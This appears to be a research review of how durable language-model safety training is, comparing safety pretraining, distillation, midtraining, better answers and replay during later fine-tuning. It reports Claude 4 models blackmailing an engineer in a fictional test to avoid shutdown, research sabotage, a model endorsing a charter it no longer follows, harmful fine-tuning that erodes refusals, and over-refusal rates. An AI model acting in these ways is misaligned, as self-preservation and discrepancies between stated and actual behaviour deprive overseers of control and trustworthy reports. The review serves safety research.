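
Without early exposure, pretraining leaves the specialized feature near zero because the web text never activates it. The music stage activates it, but the feature's weights are so small that it hardly grows, so the network can only improve by raising the shared feature from 1 to 4. Training on the chemistry text then returns the shared feature to 1, which erases the improvement.

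Now suppose that 20% of the pretraining text is about music. The average target strength over that mixture is 2 for the specialized feature (0.2 × 10) and 1.6 for the shared one (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4). Networks of this kind learn stronger features first, so the specialized feature develops before the shared one. The music stage can then raise the specialized feature to 10, where it stays because the chemistry text never activates it.

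The table shows the squared errors on the music text, summed over both features. In the last row, pretraining continues until the network has also learned the shared feature.

| Features learned in pretraining | Error after music | Error after chemistry | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared only (no early exposure) | 100 | 109 | 9 |
| Specialized only (early exposure) | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Both (early exposure, longer pretraining) | 0 | 9 | 9 |

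Early exposure leads to a much lower final error in both cases, but it reduces forgetting only if pretraining stops before the network learns the shared feature, which is the case Feng and colleagues analyse. Early exposure also helps immediately in this example, whereas in their experiments the benefit appeared only after later training. The theory therefore explains how something learned early could survive, but not the whole pattern of results.

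The published proof also has two assumptions that contradict each other. One makes the specialized feature less than half as strong as the disagreement over the shared feature, while the other requires the specialized feature to be the stronger of the two in the mixed text. Dropping the first assumption, as this example does, seems to repair the proof.

The theory suggests that a model that learns early to refuse certain requests might do so with features that only those requests activate. Training on mathematics problems would then not change those features. A model that learns refusal late might rely on features that also shape the opening of ordinary answers, which almost any further training will change. The theory does not predict the same protection against training on harmful examples, because they activate the specialized features too.

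This is only an analogy so far, because Feng and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not whether they refuse. The benefit was also uneven at the larger size. Early exposure noticeably improved the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one when the new training used a more modern mixture, which included some safety examples, but not when it used another collection of instructions.

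### Passing safety pretraining on to other models

Pretraining a model again to make it safer is expensive, so Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to transfer the benefit of safety pretraining to models that had gone through ordinary pretraining. Their teacher model was SafeLM-1.7B, whose pretraining data included rewritten web text, refusals and educational articles about harm.

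They used on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own answer to a prompt. At each position in the answer, the teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Training can therefore correct the mistakes the student actually makes. They also trained the student on ordinary instructions and safety examples to keep its general abilities.

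Shang and colleagues then trained every model on GSM8K for one pass through the data. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers on four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B, with safety post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, safety post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, distilled on its own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% |
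| SmolLM2-1.7B, distilled on the teacher's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, distilled from a teacher without safety pretraining | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety post-training only | 0.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, distilled on its own answers | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety post-training only | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, distilled on its own answers | 0.4% | 11.9% |

For SmolLM2, distillation cut the rise in harmful answers from 11.6 points to 5.0, while the safety-pretrained model's rate rose by only 0.6. The student's own pretraining included none of this material, so early exposure can't explain its gain. Nor can the prompts alone, because distillation from a teacher without safety pretraining left the student no more durable than ordinary post-training did. The gain depended on the safety-pretrained teacher's predictions and on training the student on answers it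 had generated itself. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that what a model retains depends on where its training answers come from.

The gains were smaller for the Llama models, at five to seven points. These models divide text into tokens differently from the teacher, so Shang and colleagues had to align the two sets of tokens by the text they covered. When they instead paired tokens by position, the 3-billion-parameter student gave harmful answers 23.6% of the time after the mathematics training, a higher rate than with ordinary post-training.

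For a harsher test, they replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to other BeaverTails questions. They used a different judge, so these rates are not comparable with those in the table. With no harmful data, the distilled SmolLM2 gave harmful answers 21.4% of the time and the ordinary one 38.4%. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%. At 20% and above, the distilled model had no advantage.

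This is roughly what the theory of specialized features would predict for harmful data, but the teacher's results fit it less well. The teacher, the safety-pretrained model, had a rate of only 23.2% with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%. Its pretraining had apparently given it some protection even against examples that directly opposed its safety, and distillation did not pass this protection on.

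Part of the SafeLM teacher's advantage may have nothing to do with safety. The teacher scored close to chance on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, where SmolLM2 did much better, and a weak model may give fewer answers that a judge recognizes as harmful. The safety data may not have caused this weakness, since Sam and colleagues' model trained only on safe text scored about as low on the tests both groups used. SafeLM and SmolLM2 could therefore differ in several ways besides safety, and a fair comparison would need base models of equal ability.

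### Prior, quantity or timing?

Any exposure during pretraining changes the prior, so an early start and a changed prior usually occur together. Tice and colleagues' late additions help to separate the two. Adding documents about aligned AI at the very end of base-model training produced the most favourable prior, with only 1% misaligned choices. After post-training, without the extra prompt, that model's rate rose to 15%, while the rate for the model trained on such documents throughout rose only from 9% to 13%. If only the base model's tendency mattered, the model that started at 1% should still have had the lower rate.

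Either quantity or timing could explain why it didn't, because the model with documents throughout was trained on about 11 times as many tokens from them. Timing alone doesn't explain the results well, since the model with documents only in midtraining started on them earlier than the 1% model but ended up worse, at 24%. More generally, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) notes that the evidence that midtraining effects survive post-training is mixed.

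Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closest to isolating the effect of when safety behaviours are taught. They had a separate model write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, following a written set of values. One model with 3 billion parameters had these reflections in its training data from the start of pretraining, and another had the same reflections only in midtraining. Both then went through identical post-training.

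The model that started early followed the written values more closely than the one that started in midtraining. It also made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, with an advantage of 19 percentage points. In smaller models with less pretraining, that advantage was about four points. But starting in midtraining was as good or better for resistance to adversarial prompts. The benefits of starting early also shrank when the post-training answers did not express the same character as the reflections.

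These results don't show which behaviours would survive further training. Minder and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could give the early and late versions the same mathematics training and compare how much of each behaviour remains. Because both versions were trained on the same reflections, the amount of safety data could not explain a difference. To separate the effect of timing from that of the prior, they would also have to choose behaviours that the two base models show equally often.

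## Where to put alignment effort

A developer who wants safe behaviour to last can change the pretraining data, the midtraining data or the answers used to teach safety, or can work to maintain safety during later training. Which option looks best depends on why safe behaviour is fragile. If models fall back to what they learned in pretraining, the developer should change what they learn there. If the problem is training on stock refusals, better answers should help most. If later training removes the behaviours it conflicts with, the developer should focus on that later training. But a method can work even if the theory behind it is wrong, so its measured benefits and drawbacks matter more than which theory supports it.

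### Changing the pretraining data

Teaching safety during pretraining makes most sense if the elasticity hypothesis is right, or if behaviours simply last longer when a model learns them early. It is also the most expensive option. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, and other language models first had to write about 11 billion tokens of documents. Trying a different mix of documents requires another run. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

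The documents about aligned AI also cost some general ability. The table shows test scores after post-training.

| When the model read the documents | Average of seven tests | General knowledge | School science | Physical common sense | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49% | 53% | 85% | 66% | 35% |
| Throughout | 45% | 51% | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| Midtraining only | 47% | 47% | 83% | 58% | 37% |
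| At the very end | 47% | 47% | 83% | 63% | 36% |

The average loss of four points, which Tice and colleagues describe as minimal, includes losses of 11 points on two of the tests. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the loss the documents caused.

Adding the documents at the very end of the base model's training takes far less compute. It took one billion extra tokens, half of them ordinary text, compared with 550 billion for the rest of the training. If computing time is proportional to tokens, that is about 36 hours instead of 20,000. After post-training, the resulting model was almost as well aligned as the one trained on the documents throughout.

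Changing the pretraining data still leaves a model vulnerable to later training that encourages the opposite behaviour. Even when documents were included throughout pretraining, training on harmful advice made the models broadly misaligned.

### The case for midtraining

Midtraining appeals to developers because they can start from a base model they already have. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Teaching Claude Why*, citing a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down.

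They attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations. When a model had to act on its own using software tools, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. On this explanation, the models returned to pretrained behaviour because they had never learned safe behaviour for such situations, not because later training had eroded it.

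Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the model's expectations by training it on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories did not target blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

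Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the gains survived reinforcement learning. Versions of a smaller Claude model trained on the documents started out better aligned than one that was not, and remained so. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

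OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less success. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, and another on the documents about misaligned AI. They then trained both copies, and a third trained on neither set, to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

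On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected, though the differences were small. In conversations, the two models trained on documents did at least as well as the third on every test, but neither was consistently better than the other. On agentic tasks, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by drawing the model's attention to alignment, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

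Anthropic and OpenAI used different documents and different later training, so we can't tell which difference explains the disagreement. Anthropic's documents described a whole character and the reasons for its choices, while OpenAI's described AIs facing particular dilemmas. Developers can't assume that one company's method will work with another's training.

### A charter that 164 examples overturned

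In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines and colleagues tested whether midtraining survives later training that conflicts with it. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews, and wrote two rules for the clerk. Under one, a charter, the clerk rules out unqualified crews and then favours those that have had less work. Under the other, it maximizes profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

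Copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, were midtrained on documents about clerks who follow one rule or the other. Each copy saw 190 million tokens of these documents (about 47.5 million tokens, shown four times), mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. A control copy saw only ordinary text. After a short round of general instruction training, every copy learned the task from 8,192 examples.

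In the first version of these examples, the charter and the profit rule always picked the same crew, so the examples gave no reason to prefer either rule. In the other versions, the two rules disagreed in 164 of the examples (2%), and the answers always followed one of them. The researchers then tested the models on new voyages where the rules disagreed. The table shows how often each model followed the charter.

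| Midtraining documents | No conflicting examples | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

Midtraining clearly worked when the examples left the choice open. But 164 examples that conflicted with the charter cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. Those examples contained between 45,000 and 180,000 tokens, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens about the charter barely helped, with charter-following at 17% after the same examples.

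The result is less surprising than the figure of 2% makes it sound. The other 98% of the examples fit both rules, so only the 164 showed which rule to follow, and all of them favoured the same one. This is what we would expect if later training removes the behaviours it trains against. Most of the effect of midtraining also disappeared when the researchers included examples that favoured each rule equally often, 10% for each.

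The loss looks less uniform when the models are compared with the control. Without conflicting examples, the model midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, against 55% for the control. After the 164 examples favouring the charter, the rates were 46% and 9%, so the gap was still 37 points, while the advantage of charter midtraining over the control shrank from 53 points to 8. The profit rule may have lasted better in GLM because the model already tended towards it. But in Gemma 3 27B, conflicting examples removed most of the effect of midtraining in both directions. Each result comes from a single run.

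The model trained on the 164 profit examples had mostly stopped following the charter, and followed it less often as the charter's choice became more expensive, but it still described and endorsed the charter. Baines and colleagues quizzed the models on the charter's clauses, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas between rules and profit. This model answered much like the one that followed the charter 90% of the time. Interviewing a model is therefore a poor way to find out whether its training has survived.

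The invented world helps to isolate the effect of midtraining, but it limits what we can conclude about elasticity from the result. The experiment tests a tendency that a model picked up from millions of tokens late in its training. A tendency formed over trillions of tokens of pretraining might be much harder to overturn.

### Rules that the examples never showed

Developers want midtraining to cover situations that they can't demonstrate. To test whether it does, Baines and colleagues trained models on examples that all followed the charter but never depended on two of its seven clauses. Models with and without charter midtraining learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly. On the two that weren't demonstrated, midtraining raised GLM's rate of following the charter from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%.

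Even these gains came partly from worked cases in the midtraining documents. They shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that applied the two clauses to particular cases. In a separate test with Gemma 3 12B, where the examples fitted both rules, midtraining raised charter-following from 22% to 65% with worked cases but only to 37% without them.

A second setting used "Python 4", an invented programming language with unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The researchers midtrained models on documents about the language, then trained them on programs that used four of its rules and left out four others. GLM used the omitted rules in 75% of the relevant tests before this second stage of training, 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. The training programs had to run without errors or warnings, so most of them probably did not break the omitted rules.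 The decline is therefore some evidence against the idea that later training removes only what it directly opposes. Perhaps the models learned a general style of programming that did not include the omitted rules.

Reinforcement learning gave weaker results than supervised training on the shipping task. The researchers took the change that midtraining had made to a base model's weights and added it to the public assistant version of Gemma 4 26B. After supervised training on examples that fitted both rules, this model followed the charter 20 to 34 points more often than a control, depending on which of the paper's results is used. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the advantage was 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

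One possible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers a model already gives. Before learning the task, the model with charter midtraining chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's choice (32% to 26%). When the researchers let it reason first, it had a moderate advantage over the control, but reinforcement learning slightly reduced that advantage. It often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options as it reasoned, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

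The results for real values are more favourable. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains models on documents about the principles they should follow, before fine-tuning them on examples of good conduct. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good examples with bad ones and also reproduced the paper's main test, which puts models in situations where they could act against the people they work for. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct misbehaved.

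| Bad examples in the fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |

The original model misbehaved 67% of the time. With midtraining, the rate reached that level once 20% of the examples were bad, or 80% for Qwen3-32B. So midtraining reduced the effect of conflicting examples, but by less than Li and colleagues had reported.

Another of their claims replicated less well. They had found that midtraining can determine which broad value a model learns from examples of a narrow preference, such as whether it takes a liking for cream cheese to reflect thrift or patriotism. When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models and two values, midtraining clearly strengthened the effect of the later examples in only six of the 12 cases.

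Baines and colleagues warn that they ran most conditions only once and that AI companies may have better methods. Their results suggest that midtraining helps guide a model where later examples leave a choice open, but that developers also have to check those examples for conflicts.

### Writing better answers

If safety is fragile because of how developers teach it, effort should go into improving the answers used in safety training. After harmless fine-tuning, models trained on natural answers were safer than models trained on stock refusals, but much of the erosion remained. According to Kutasov and colleagues, good answers also help a model behave well in unfamiliar situations, which is a separate reason to improve them.

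Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios resembling the ones it had failed, with answers in which the AI behaved well, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of 3 million tokens, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The quality of the answers again accounted for most of the improvement. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, misbehaviour was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit than models trained on scenarios like those in the test.

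This approach needs little computing, but developers have to write, check and revise the answers carefully. They also have to avoid training on data too similar to their own tests, because a model can then pass the tests without becoming safer elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues measured how far good behaviour spread but didn't test whether it survived training that opposed it, so we can learn little about erosion from their results.

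Training with rewards can also produce broadly good behaviour. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved alignment on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered. The gains also persisted under adversarial pressure, but that does not show they would survive further training.

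### Upkeep during later training

Upkeep means continuing to train a model for safety while it learns something else. The idea follows most directly from the view that later training removes the behaviours it works against, but upkeep could also help under the other two explanations because it retrains the safety behaviour whenever the model is trained on something new.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, 2026) tested replay, a common form of upkeep that mixes earlier kinds of examples into the new data. They trained two assistants to write code, summarize German news and answer science questions, one task after another. They added the same 500 replay examples to each task's 5,000 examples. The replay examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that looked harmful, with helpful answers.

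A model can learn from the replay examples either by reproducing the supplied answers or by matching the original assistant's predictions on them. The table shows averages over three task orders. The last two columns give the share of harmless requests refused in an ordinary test and in a harder one.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless refused | Harmless refused, harder test |
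|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original assistant | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| | Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| | Replay, supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| | Replay, original predictions | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | Replay, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original assistant | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| | Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| | Replay, supplied answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
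| | Replay, original predictions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| | Replay, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Training on the supplied answers made both models much safer than they were originally, but they also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the ordinary test. Matching the original predictions mostly kept the models as they were, including their faults. That suits a model like Llama, which was already fairly safe, but does little for Mistral, which originally answered half of the harmful requests.

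Erosion also had a benefit on the harder test. Task training alone cut Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 72% to 11%, though it also made the model answer far more harmful ones. A developer who wants to keep that improvement needs replay examples that teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones. For Mistral, replay sets with equal numbers of each reduced refusals of harmless requests on the harder test by 11 to 15 points, but raised harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

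Choosing the safety examples well helps most when there are few of them. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. They compared randomly chosen examples with refusals spread evenly over different kinds of harm. The table shows the average harm score on a scale from 0 to 4.

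| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals from every category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Pham and colleagues found that carefully selecting safety examples made almost no difference when they used 1,000 of them. Their main result, a 41% reduction in harm, came from a different selection method with 100 examples. That is 0.5% of the training data, not the 0.05% given in the abstract. They also found that adding too many safety examples made models refuse harmless requests. They do not specify whether they started from the pretrained version of Llama 2. If they did, the experiment shows more about teaching safety during fine-tuning than about preserving it.

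Developers also need to retest safety after every change, because the effect of each change is hard to predict. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral on science questions, then summaries, then code, without replay, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 52% to 65% and then 73%, before falling to 58%. After training on science questions, Llama answered 10% of harmful requests when that task came first, but an average of 48% when it came last.

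Performance on the new tasks doesn't show whether a model has become less safe. Mistral's average coding score stayed between 53 and 54 whether it answered 1% or 70% of harmful requests. Measuring the refusal direction can't replace testing the model on harmful requests either, since the safest version of Mistral had moved farther from the original direction than a version that answered 47% of them.

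The tests should therefore measure both harmful answers and excessive refusal. They should also include the work the model will do, since Baines and colleagues' model gave reassuring answers about a charter it no longer followed. Compressed models need the same tests, because compression can weaken refusal without any training.

### Who trains the model next?

A safety behaviour that erodes easily needs someone to keep maintaining it during later training. This is manageable for a developer that runs all of that training, because it can add safety examples at each stage, remove conflicting ones and go back to an earlier version if a test fails.

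A developer that releases the weights gives up this control. It can publish safety examples and tests along with the model, but it cannot make anyone use them. It has to rely on the protections it built in before release, and how well these lasted depended on who did the later training. Safety pretraining held up well when later users trained on mathematics, but 164 conflicting examples could redirect a midtrained model, and anyone who wants to remove a refusal can easily write that many. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data gave the most durable protection against deliberate removal. But filtering protects only against misuse of that knowledge, and it also makes the model less useful for legitimate work on the same subject.

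Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer chooses the training data, but the company can inspect it, mix in its own safety examples and test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it.

The table compares these situations by how the measures performed in experiments, so it does not depend on whether conflict with pretraining makes a behaviour fragile.

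| Situation | Where to start | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs all later training | Replay with harmful and similar harmless requests, and tests after each stage | Excessive refusal, and failures outside the tests |
| The model will face situations the developer cannot demonstrate | Answers that explain their reasons, supported by midtraining | A few conflicting examples can override the midtraining |
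| Customers fine-tune a hosted model | Inspecting their data, adding safety examples and testing the result | Harmless-looking data that weakens refusal in untested ways |
| Released weights, ordinary users | Safety data in pretraining if affordable, otherwise late in base-model training | Less general ability, and erosion that nobody checks for |
| Released weights, hostile users | Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining | Harm that does not depend on the missing knowledge |

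If conflict with pretraining turned out to make behaviours fragile, the advice would change most for developers who release their weights. They could not repair those behaviours later, so they would have more reason to change the pretraining data, starting with behaviours that base models rarely show. A developer that controls later training would still start with replay, but could devote more of its safety examples to the behaviours most at odds with the base model.
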